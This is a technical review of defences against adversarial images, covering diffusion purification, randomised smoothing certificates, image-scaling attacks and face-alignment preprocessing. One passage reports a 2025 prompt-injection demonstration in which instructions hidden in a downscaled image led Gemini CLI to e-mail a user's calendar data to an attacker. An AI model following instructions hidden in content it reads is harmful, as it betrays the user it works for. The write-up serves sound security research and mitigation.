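DiffPure has higher clean accuracy than that adversarially trained network, at 90.07% against 87.51% in Lee and Kim's tests. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports 94.78% for the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 without a purifier. If an attack reduces the ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero and all mistakes are equally harmful, DiffPure has the best overall accuracy of the three only when between about 9% and 13% of images are attacked. The ordinary classifier does better below that range, and adversarial training does better above it. This comparison leaves out the computation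 needed to run the diffusion model.

Purification compares better with adversarial training on ImageNet. Under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255 with a ResNet-50, DiffPure kept 38.71% accuracy and Lee and Kim's purifier kept 42.15%, while the best adversarially trained network in their comparison kept 39.11%. However, 20 steps is a short attack. When Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack for 100 steps against DiffPure with a different classifier, a WideResNet-50-2, a majority vote over eight runs classified only 29.69% of images correctly.

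### Low-frequency attacks

The attacks described so far limit how much each pixel may change. Kassis and colleagues also designed one that instead limits LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look, to 0.05. It changes pixels directly and then mixes each one with its neighbours, using weights that the attacker optimises separately for every position. Individual pixels may change by more than 8/255, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of norm-bounded attacks.

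The mixing produces low-frequency changes, which are smooth and spread over many pixels. Noise with a standard deviation of 43 grey levels hides a shift of 10 levels in a single pixel. But averaging over an 8-by-8 block reduces the noise to about 5 levels, so a shift of 10 across the whole block is detectable. A diffusion model is also likely to keep such a shift, because real photographs contain many gradual changes in brightness.

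On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with a majority vote over 128 runs kept 2.73% accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% with a WideResNet-70-16. On ImageNet, with eight runs, all three classifiers had 0% accuracy. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better, with 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Wesego and Rooshenas repeated the low-frequency attack in 2026 with a WideResNet-28-10. They used 64 CIFAR-10 images and 20 draws per attack step, and averaged the results over three trials. Accuracy was 0.0% both for DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and for a purifier that denoises in a single step. The sample is small, but the result agrees with that of Kassis and colleagues.

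### Why purification works at all

DiffPure protects an ordinary classifier against norm-bounded attacks, though less than first reported. Researchers disagree about why. The original explanation is that noise washes out the perturbation and the diffusion model returns the image to the clean data. Another is that randomness keeps the attacker from finding a reliable attack direction. A third is that purification compresses the input, which brings nearby images closer together. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) considers compression alongside randomness and geometry.

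A one-dimensional example shows that all three can be partly true. Suppose each clean "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each value is its own class. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and get y, the best estimate of the clean value is tanh(4y).

If y moves from 1.0 to 0.9, the estimate moves from 0.9993 to 0.9985, which is less than a hundredth of the change in y. But if y moves from 0.05 to −0.05, the estimate moves from about 0.20 to −0.20, four times the change in y. Like rounding, the denoiser shrinks most small changes and enlarges those near a boundary.

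A diffusion model draws a clean value instead of an average, so in this example it always returns exactly −1 or +1. If an attacker moves +1 down to 0.3, the model returns +1 in about seven runs out of ten and −1 in the other three. A purified image can therefore look natural and still have the wrong class, as the Defense-GAN results on handwritten digits had already suggested.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the role of randomness by telling the attacker which random numbers the purifier will draw. This makes the purifier a fixed function, so the attacker can tailor a perturbation to it. If DiffPure removed perturbations, it should still resist this attack. The paper concludes that diffusion purifiers mainly use randomness to avoid effective attack directions and cannot remove the perturbation itself.

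This tests the explanation more than the defence's security, because a real defender can draw new random numbers after the attacker submits an image. The paper also proposes a remedy, ADDT, which trains the diffusion model on attacked images so that it learns to remove perturbations. The purifier then depends on which attacks the developer expects.

Nie and colleagues' results seemed to support the randomness explanation. When they replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. However, the attacks used adjoint gradients, so the random version may have seemed stronger because it was harder to attack.

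Lee and Kim made a similar comparison with better gradients, using DDPM, which adds fresh noise during denoising, and DDIM, which normally doesn't. At t* = 0.1, DDPM kept 44.77% accuracy under attack and DDIM kept 37.15%. At t* = 0.2, DDPM kept 50.43% and DDIM kept 51.29%. Fresh noise during denoising therefore seems to matter less than the original comparison suggested. Both methods first add random noise to the image, however, so randomness could still play a large role overall.

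The majority-vote results also suggest that unpredictability is only part of the explanation. A vote over 128 runs is nearly deterministic, and an attacker can estimate its gradients fairly well, yet 47.72% of images were still classified correctly under attack. Adding noise and averaging the answers makes the system's output change more gradually as the input changes, which can support a formal guarantee.

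Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped how several purifiers respond to small perturbations and found that purification rarely restored the original response. More often, it weakened the perturbation by smoothing it into a consistent direction, which fits compression better than a return to the clean image.

Kassis and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack turns the purifier into a generator of adversarial images, and they present a theorem to support this. The theorem's notation treats the diffusion model's weights as depending on the input, although the weights stay fixed and only the model's output changes. The proof shows that averaging gradients over enough random draws gives the right direction for raising the chance of an error. It doesn't show that an attack within a given budget will succeed, so the evidence against DiffPure comes mainly from the experiments.

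### NADD

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) is one of two new purifiers that appeared in 2026 in response to the weaknesses of earlier ones. It adds more noise than DiffPure and then corrects for the loss of content. During denoising, it steers the image to between a minimum and a maximum distance from the input, because an output very close to an attacked input may keep the attack, while a distant one may show a different object. NADD also adds extra noise during denoising to dilute what remains of the perturbation.

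On ImageNet, NADD kept 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Nguyen and colleagues call this a record, 2.07 points above the previous best, which, given the gap, was probably Lee and Kim's 42.15%. Lee and Kim measured this with PGD, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 17 points more than AutoAttack did. Unless both purifiers faced the same attack, a two-point lead is too small to show that NADD is more robust.

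The gain in speed is much clearer. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier. It needs only 29 denoising steps, which also makes it practical to compute gradients through the whole process. Nguyen and colleagues say the robustness doesn't come from obfuscated gradients. However, they developed NADD and ran the tests themselves, and it is unclear whether an outside team has tried to break it.

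### TARO

TARO, from Wesego and Rooshenas, doesn't run the usual denoising process from start to finish. It repeatedly adjusts the image towards a target built from denoised versions of it. One version, u_c, comes from adding a lot of noise and keeps the broad structure. The other, u_f, comes from adding less noise and keeps more detail. The target is

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).

The setting that worked best against ℓ∞ attacks was γ = 1.5, which places the target beyond the detailed version. If a pixel is 0.40 in u_c and 0.50 in u_f, its target is 0.55. Doubling γ to 3 lowered accuracy under attack from 87.04% to 55.79%.

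In the main CIFAR-10 test, plain TARO with a WideResNet-28-10 had 93.41% accuracy on clean images and 88.27% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 with 20 draws per step. An adversarially trained network in the same comparison had 66.01% accuracy under attack. But the attack on TARO used a single step to approximate the gradient through TARO's repeated adjustments, and similar shortcuts had inflated earlier scores.

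Wesego and Rooshenas themselves show how much such shortcuts can matter. CLIPure, an earlier purifier, also adjusts each image by following a gradient. In one dimension, an adjustment has the form

z₁ = z₀ − ηL′(z₀),

so z₁ changes with z₀ at the rate 1 − ηL″(z₀). If ηL″ is 1.5, the correct rate is −0.5. A program that treats L′ as a constant gets a rate of 1 instead, and the attack pushes the pixel the wrong way. Standard software does this by default. CLIPure's two versions had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%, and both fell to 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255 with the correct gradient.

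When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through all of TARO's adjustments on 128 images, plain TARO's accuracy was 71.09%, about 17 points lower than in the main test. A combined version, TARO-2-AA, reached 87.50%. It adds a second network trained on attacked images to learn what adversarial perturbations look like, so it is less independent of particular attacks than DiffPure.

Even the full-gradient test may not be strong enough. Score-Opt-O, another purifier that adjusts each image, kept 64.96% accuracy under the approximate PGD attack but 74.22% under the supposedly stricter AutoAttack, so AutoAttack may again be the weaker attack on such purifiers. A longer PGD attack with complete gradients and many random draws would be a better test, but Wesego and Rooshenas don't report one.

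TARO-2-AA also kept 90.10% accuracy in the same 64-image setup under the low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure to 0.0%. That is only about three percentage points below its clean accuracy of about 93%. Either the method is highly resistant to smooth perturbations or the attack was too weak to defeat it. Low-frequency images made against DiffPure also failed to fool TARO-2-AA, but those images were not designed for it.

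To check for obfuscated gradients, Wesego and Rooshenas removed a step in TARO's code that blocks part of the gradient. Accuracy fell by less than two points, but this check also used the approximate PGD attack. No other team appears to have published an attack on TARO. More demanding tests are possible. For example, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients through purifiers that are both random and iterative.

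## Denoising with a provable guarantee for any pretrained classifier

DiffPure's measured accuracy under attack fell from about 70% to under 50% as attacks improved, and a better attack could reduce it further. Randomised smoothing loses some accuracy on clean images but provides a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's answer.

### A majority vote under noise

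The method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each has standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.25, this is about 64 grey levels out of 255, much more than the attacker typically adds to any one pixel.

Suppose a noisy copy gets label A with probability at least p, and any other label with probability at most q. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote still returns A for every image within an ℓ₂ distance of

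R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. R is called the certified radius. In practice they set q = 1 − p, which gives R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. An attacker with this budget could change one pixel value by 82 grey levels, or a hundred values by 8 each.

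The formula comes from the worst case, which is the most fragile classifier that still labels 90% of the noisy copies of x as A. A classifier is most fragile if the 10% it mislabels are the copies whose noise points furthest in the direction of δ, because those become relatively more common once the attacker adds δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of 0.32 from x. Adding δ moves the noisy copies towards this boundary. After a move of 0.2, 68% of them are still on A's side, and after 0.32 exactly half are. Every other classifier that starts with 90% keeps at least as many votes for A, so a perturbation shorter than 0.32 can't overturn the majority.

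The proof depends on the classifier only through p. It doesn't involve gradients, so obfuscated gradients can't inflate the result, and it holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p and q alone can't justify a larger radius.

The guarantee is weak against perturbations that change every pixel. A change of 8/255 to every value has an ℓ₂ length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224-by-224 colour image. A radius of 0.32 covers a uniform change of only about 1.5 grey levels on the CIFAR-10 image and 0.2 on the larger one. *GSmooth* (2022) cites earlier work showing that smoothing scales badly to larger images for the ℓ∞ norm. The certified accuracies below are therefore not comparable with robust accuracies at 4/255 or 8/255.

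### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top label, then another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p. They accept a 0.1% chance of issuing an invalid certificate. If the lower bound isn't above one half, the system abstains. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make the system abstain by using a perturbation just inside the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie.

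The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p at this error rate is only 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 at σ = 0.25. A larger σ raises the limit but destroys more of the image.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certificate at least that large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 (67% clean accuracy) and 12% at radius 3 (44% clean accuracy). They had to train the classifier on noisy images, because a classifier trained without heavy noise mislabels most noisy copies.

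### Removing the noise before classification

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser g in front of an unmodified classifier f. The vote is then over the outputs of f(g(x + noise)). Since the theorem holds for any function, it holds for f and g together.

This denoiser has an easier task than the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, which had to remove a perturbation chosen by the attacker. It only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender adds and the attacker cannot influence. If it removes the noise poorly, the system certifies fewer images, but the certificates it issues remain valid.

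Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, using two kinds of loss. One measures the pixel difference between the denoised image and the clean one, which requires neither labels nor a classifier. The other, the stability loss, penalises the denoiser when a classifier labels the denoised image differently from the clean one. For this loss, the developer can pass gradients through the classifier if its weights are available, and uses surrogate classifiers otherwise.

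The table compares denoisers trained with and without access to the classifier. Each cell gives certified accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. In the last column, the classifier itself was trained on noisy images.

| Dataset and radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, no access | Denoiser, access | Classifier trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4 (12) | 31 (56) | 33 (60) | 52 (70) |
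| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0 (0) | 12 (34) | 14 (38) | 39 (62) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7 (10) | 45 (81) | 56 (72) | 59 (77) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3 (9) | 20 (68) | 41 (62) | 45 (77) |

On ImageNet, access to the protected classifier adds only two points. That classifier was a ResNet-50 and the surrogates were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, so the gap may be small partly because the networks are similar. On CIFAR-10, access doubles certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and the denoiser nearly matches a classifier trained on noise.

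Denoisers trained only to minimise pixel differences produced better-looking images but did worse than those trained with the stability loss. In one example, a stability-trained denoiser covered a picture of an elephant with strange artefacts. Liao and colleagues had found the same pattern with adversarial noise.

Salman and colleagues also put their denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, which they could only query. On 100 ImageNet pictures, both kinds of denoiser gave better certified accuracy than smoothing alone. To limit the cost, they used only 100 noisy copies of each picture, which limits the certified radius to about 0.37 at their noise level of 0.25 and an error rate of 0.1%.

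### An off-the-shelf diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model and trained nothing. Like the model in DiffPure, it expects images of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, whereas smoothing produces x + σ · noise. To convert one into the other, the system

1. finds the timestep at which (1 − α)/α = σ²
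2. multiplies the noisy image by √α
3. runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image
4. classifies the estimate.

For example, σ = 0.5 corresponds to α = 0.8, because 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. (Here σ is on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1, so the certified radius has to be halved for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.)

DiffPure removes noise in many small steps, but here a single step worked better than the usual random multi-step process. With heavy noise, the multi-step process adds sharp details that may belong to another object, while one step leaves a blurry but mostly faithful picture. One step also takes much less computation, which matters because each image needs thousands of copies. A newer deterministic sampler did better than one step, raising one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0, but it runs the diffusion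 model 35 times per copy.

The ImageNet system used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a large vision transformer with 88.6% accuracy on its own. Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each noise level.

| σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
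| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros follow from the limit of 3.2σ that 10,000 copies impose. They don't mean that an attacker would succeed on every image.

The best earlier result at radius 0.5 was 57%, so the gain is 14 points. In Carlini and colleagues' own comparison, a method called DRT is slightly ahead at radii 1.5 (39.8%) and 2 (30.4%) and well ahead at 3 (23.4%), although they say their method leads at radii up to 2. They suspect that the diffusion model starts to invent content when the noise is this heavy.

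At σ = 0.25, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 5.8 points. If attacks would otherwise always succeed and all mistakes are equally harmful, it improves overall accuracy when attacks within radius 0.5 affect more than about 8% of images. This comparison ignores computing time. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and processed 825 copies a second, so one certificate took about two minutes. Their ImageNet system needed 1.5 seconds per copy, so 10,000 copies would take about four hours on one graphics card.

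### What carries over to a new classifier

Here, different teams built the diffusion model and the classifier, neither intending them for defence, and a user can replace either one. But the certificate depends on how often this classifier correctly labels this denoiser's output, so a user who replaces either part has to run the noisy copies again for a new certificate.

Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much the classifier matters. They used the same diffusion model with two classifiers, a Wide-ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT), and tested each as published and after fine-tuning on denoised images. All figures are percentages.

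| Classifier | Clean, σ = 0.25 | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 26.1 |
| ViT | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 36.4 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |

Without any defence, the Wide-ResNet scores 95.2% and the ViT 97.9%. The gap grows from 2.7 points to 7.3 in certified accuracy at radius 0.5, so accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how well a classifier will do behind the denoiser. Fine-tuning raises the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy above that of the unmodified ViT at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, although the ViT was trained on far more images.

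Gao and colleagues found that fitting a classifier to a random preprocessor makes attacks easier. Fine-tuning instead raises certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the classifier labels its noisy copies correctly by a wide enough margin. Fitting the classifier to the noise widens that margin, and a defence's own mistakes can't improve its score on this measure.

The range of noise used to train the denoiser also affects accuracy. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on restricted ranges of noise and measured a ViT's accuracy on their outputs. With a model trained only at σ = 0.5, the ViT's accuracy was 60.1% at that level and 14.5% at σ = 0.25. With one trained on the full range, it was 72.3% and 85.5% respectively. This helps explain why diffusion models beat Salman and colleagues' denoisers, each of which was trained at a single noise level. Training on the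 full range also lets the user change σ without retraining the denoiser.

### Work since 2025

Diffusion denoising is still a common way to build certified systems. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers this way but varies the noise level between images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses a mismatch between the denoiser's output and the images the classifier was trained on.

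*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested denoising in several steps on 250 ImageNet images. The extra steps add randomness, which makes the labels less consistent. Taking five votes for each noisy copy reduced this inconsistency and raised certified accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy. Voting makes the most common label even more common, which helps on easy images and presumably hurts on those the system usually gets wrong.

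Other work tries to reduce the number of copies. *RRISE* (2026) trains a small model on vote counts collected in advance. For a new image, the model predicts a cautious lower bound on p in one pass instead of thousands, and certified accuracy stays close to that of full sampling. This is worthwhile when a user certifies many images with the same classifier and noise. A user who changes the classifier would presumably have to collect new counts and retrain the small model. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation and have a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs and not for each one.

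*LipNeXt* (2026) argues against smoothing where a guarantee must be absolute, because even an error rate below 0.1% leaves some false certificates. It instead limits the Lipschitz constant of the classifier itself, in models with up to billions of parameters. This gives a deterministic guarantee but requires a specially built classifier, so users can't add it to an existing one.

### Voting over rotations and translations

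*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) takes the vote over randomly rotated or shifted copies instead. The same proof applies, with angles in place of pixel noise, if rotating by γ and then by β equals a single rotation by β + γ. With random angles of standard deviation 30° and p = 0.9, the certified radius would be 30 × 1.28, or about 38°.

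Whole-pixel cyclic translations combine in this way, but rotations of a pixel image don't, because they require interpolation. Half-pixel shifts have the same problem. Linear interpolation turns the row (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and a second half-pixel shift gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25). A single whole-pixel shift gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which differs from that result by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.61.

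Fischer and colleagues handle this with two layers of smoothing. The inner layer votes over pixel noise, so that interpolation errors up to some size E can't change its answer. The outer layer votes over angles. The proof then holds if E really does bound the error, and they offer three levels of assurance about that:

- The heuristic version ignores the error and gives no certificate.
- The distributional version estimates E from sample images, so the resulting accuracy should hold for similar images.
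- The individual version bounds the error for the image that arrives, by working out every original that could have produced it.

The individual version is the hardest because the defender sees only the rotated image, and rotating it back doesn't recover the original. This version certified that the label matched the original's for 81% of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, taking about 25 seconds per image.

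The heuristic version works with unmodified classifiers. Under the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30°, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26% to 85%. But the attack targeted only the classifier, so the 85% figure applies to an attacker unaware of the defence.

Certified accuracy on photographs was much lower. In the distributional version, it was 25% for rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10 and between 6% and 12% on ImageNet, depending on how cautiously Fischer and colleagues set E. On ImageNet they also estimated the error from ten random angles per image, so formally those certificates cover only random rotations. They had to correct some of their published results because of a bug in their code, which the team behind a rival method had pointed out.

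That rival is Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*. For translations it votes over random whole-pixel shifts, filling the gap at the edge with a mirror image of the content. For rotations and scaling it needs only pixel noise:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles in the range.
2. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ₂ distance from any angle in between to the nearest of these.
3. Find the certified radius at each of the chosen angles.
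4. If every radius exceeds M and all the labels agree, certify the whole range.

M doesn't depend on the classifier, so a tester who switches to another classifier can reuse M but has to recompute the radii.

The table gives results in per cent. The last two columns show accuracy under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried, first for their system and then for an ordinary classifier.

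| Transformation | Dataset | Certified | TSS, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift up to 20 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 80.8 | 86.0 | 4.2 |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | ImageNet | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation up to 30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| Rotation up to 30° | ImageNet | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling up to 30% | ImageNet | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

On CIFAR-10 the method makes the classifier far more robust. On ImageNet, an ordinary classifier does about as well as the method under rotation and considerably better under scaling. Each attack has only one parameter to search, so the measured figures are probably close to the worst case. Using the method on ImageNet would therefore give a proof of robustness but lower accuracy on scaled images.

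The shift certificates assume mirrored edges, so they don't cover shifts where a turning camera brings new content into view. Shifman and Weiss's crop-selection bound covers that case, but only on average over images.

Both teams got their certified results with classifiers trained or fine-tuned for the purpose, so neither certified an ordinary pretrained classifier. The proofs require a system that labels noisy images consistently, but the classifier itself doesn't need this training. A diffusion denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier provides such a system. Fischer and colleagues say that their main limitation is robustness to pixel noise and that any progress on it would directly improve their certificates.

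Another approach analyses the network's calculations without sampling. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA that verifies networks against rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. The tool tightens the bounds used in earlier verifiers and runs on graphics cards. The paper reports better precision and speed than earlier work.

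## Resizing, face alignment and purification in working systems

Most products that analyse images preprocess them for reasons unrelated to security. Inception-v3, for example, expects images of 299 by 299 pixels, so a program has to shrink each photograph first. A face-recognition system also has to find the face and straighten it. These steps are part of g, as a purifier would be, and they can make the system f(g(x)) easier or harder to attack than the classifier f alone.

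### How shrinking can change a picture

Suppose a program shrinks a row of twelve pixels to three by copying only the second, sixth and tenth. If those three are black and the rest are white, the original row looks mostly white, but the smaller one is entirely black. Averaging each group of four pixels would instead produce three light grey pixels at 75% of full brightness.

In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) explain such changes with sampling theory. Evenly spaced samples determine a signal only if there are at least two per cycle of its finest detail. Here the black pixels repeat every four pixels and the program samples every fourth pixel, so it gets the same samples as it would from an all-black row. This is aliasing, which Zhang reduced inside classifiers by blurring before subsampling. An attacker can use aliasing to make the samples form a different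 picture.

Let β be the ratio of the old width to the new one, and σ the width of the window of pixels that the resizer combines for each output pixel. For a square image, the resizer uses at most (σ/β)² of the pixels. The common bilinear method has σ = 2, so shrinking an image from 2,000 to 299 pixels across uses only about 9% of its pixels. An attacker can lower this share by choosing a larger image. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people, who missed the hidden picture in most images made for the OpenCV and TensorFlow software libraries when β was above 5.

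Anti-aliasing widens the window in proportion to β, so that nearly every pixel contributes. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) made 1,000 large ImageNet pictures, each with another picture hidden in it, and shrank them with TensorFlow for Inception-v3. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the classifier gave the large picture's label and the percentage in which it gave the hidden picture's.

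| Images | Anti-aliasing | Label of the large picture | Label of the hidden picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Off | 86.9 | – |
| Attacked | Off | 0.2 | 86.6 |
| Clean | On | 85.0 | – |
| Attacked | On | 82.1 | 0.3 |

Without anti-aliasing, the classifier labels the hidden pictures about as accurately as ordinary photographs. It works normally but receives the wrong picture, so even a classifier with perfect robustness to norm-bounded perturbations would fail the same way. Anti-aliasing removes almost all of the damage but lowers clean accuracy by about two points, probably because it blurs the image slightly.

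Quiring and colleagues also tried to defeat these protections with adaptive attacks. One protection is area scaling, which weights all the pixels in a widened window equally. The attacks still produced the hidden picture every time, but they had to overwrite the large picture so heavily that the tampering was obvious.

Another protection keeps the fast resizer but first replaces each pixel the resizer will use with the median of nearby pixels it would ignore. This recovered the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attacked images and changed the prediction for about 1% of clean ones. Adaptive attacks on this filter also left visible traces. Such success is rare among defences, and Quiring and colleagues attribute it to the structure of resizing, which was simple enough for them to analyse completely.

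### Library settings and a case from 2025

Exposure to these attacks depends on the library and its settings. In the 2019 versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed windows for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Pillow widened its windows for every method except nearest-neighbour. All three libraries offered area scaling, but none used it by default.

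One reason to keep vulnerable scaling methods is that robust ones are slower. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) suggest in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that a single check for tampering may suit real-time systems better than robust scaling. The security firm Trail of Bits found in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that image libraries still differed in their anti-aliasing.

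Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, said in a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig that nobody had yet reported an attack. Five years later, Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks on several Google products and on Genspark, another AI service. These products use language models that read images, so the hidden content was written instructions for the model to follow, a technique known as prompt injection.

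In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Shrinking the picture revealed instructions, and the assistant followed them by e-mailing the user's calendar data to the attacker. This was possible partly because the assistant showed no preview of the shrunken picture and its settings allowed it to use a connected service without asking for confirmation. Vertex AI Studio, a Google tool for developers, displayed the picture only at its original size, so the user could not see the instructions.

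Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users exactly what the model receives, and requiring confirmation before sensitive actions. It advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method. However, the attack it explains in detail targets OpenCV's bicubic method, which used a fixed window in the version that Quiring and colleagues examined, so the attack is not evidence that area scaling fails.

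### Attacking the resizer and classifier together

A defence that detects or removes pictures hidden in a large image may still miss smaller adversarial perturbations hidden there. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) studies an attacker who sees only the system's final label. The attack searches for small changes to the large image that survive resizing and fool the classifier. With the same number of queries, it needed smaller perturbations against the whole system than ordinary attacks needed against the classifier alone. The paper also demonstrates the problem on a commercial image-analysis service.

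The attack kept an advantage with four of the five scaling defences tested, including the median filter, which had stopped every hidden picture in the non-adaptive tests. Fooling a classifier takes much smaller changes than hiding a new picture, so the attacker presumably no longer has to overwrite so many pixels that people notice. Testing the classifier alone would overstate the robustness of such a system, and testing the resizer separately against hidden pictures would not reveal the problem.

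### Ordinary resizing as an obstacle

Preprocessing can also weaken an attack that was not designed for it. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) generated perturbations of up to 8/255 with a ResNet-50 and tested them on other ImageNet classifiers. Many earlier tests had skipped the target classifier's normal resizing and cropping. When Li and colleagues restored these steps, average accuracy under attack rose from 86.16% to 87.79%.

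Preprocessing gave only a small gain, but the attack was also weak. Every classifier had labelled the clean images correctly, so any error counts as a successful attack, and preprocessing reduced the share of these from about 13.8% to 12.2%. A stronger attack that randomly resized and shifted the image during its search lowered accuracy to 42.4%, averaged over different choices of the attacker's own model. Normal preprocessing was also used in that test, so it offers little protection against an attacker who prepares for a range of transformations.

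### Finding and aligning faces

Face-recognition systems preprocess images in more steps. A detector finds the face, and the system crops it, aligns it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions, and resizes it. A network then converts the face into a list of numbers, and two photographs match if their lists are similar enough. In much of this research, the "attackers" are people who perturb their own photographs before posting them to avoid being identified.

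In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker access to the recognition network but varied the face detector. They tested three attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. Nearly every attack succeeded when the attacker and the system used the same detector. With different detectors, the success rate could fall as low as 22%, although some detectors crop so similarly that they were almost interchangeable.

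Changing the interpolation method used in resizing usually made little difference. These perturbations, unlike image-scaling attacks, did not depend on a resizer that ignores most pixels.

The perturbation could also weaken the attack by changing where the detector located the face. The LowKey attack lowered the similarity between the perturbed and original photographs to −0.58 when the crop stayed fixed. When the same detector ran again on the perturbed photograph, the crop shifted slightly and the similarity fell only to −0.30, even though the attacker had the right detector.

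Croft and colleagues left out alignment. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) included it in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* and scored the same perturbed files in two ways. The first shrinks the whole photograph, as many published evaluations do. The second detects, aligns and crops the face, as working systems normally do. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the system failed to match with the person's unperturbed original.

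| Attack | Whole photograph | Aligned face |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, a standard attack with momentum | 54.8 | 24.4 |
| An attack that concentrates its changes on the face | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| TIP-IM, designed for aligned faces | 17.8 | 42.9 |
| MI-FGSM, redesigned to pass through alignment | 68.2 | 74.6 |

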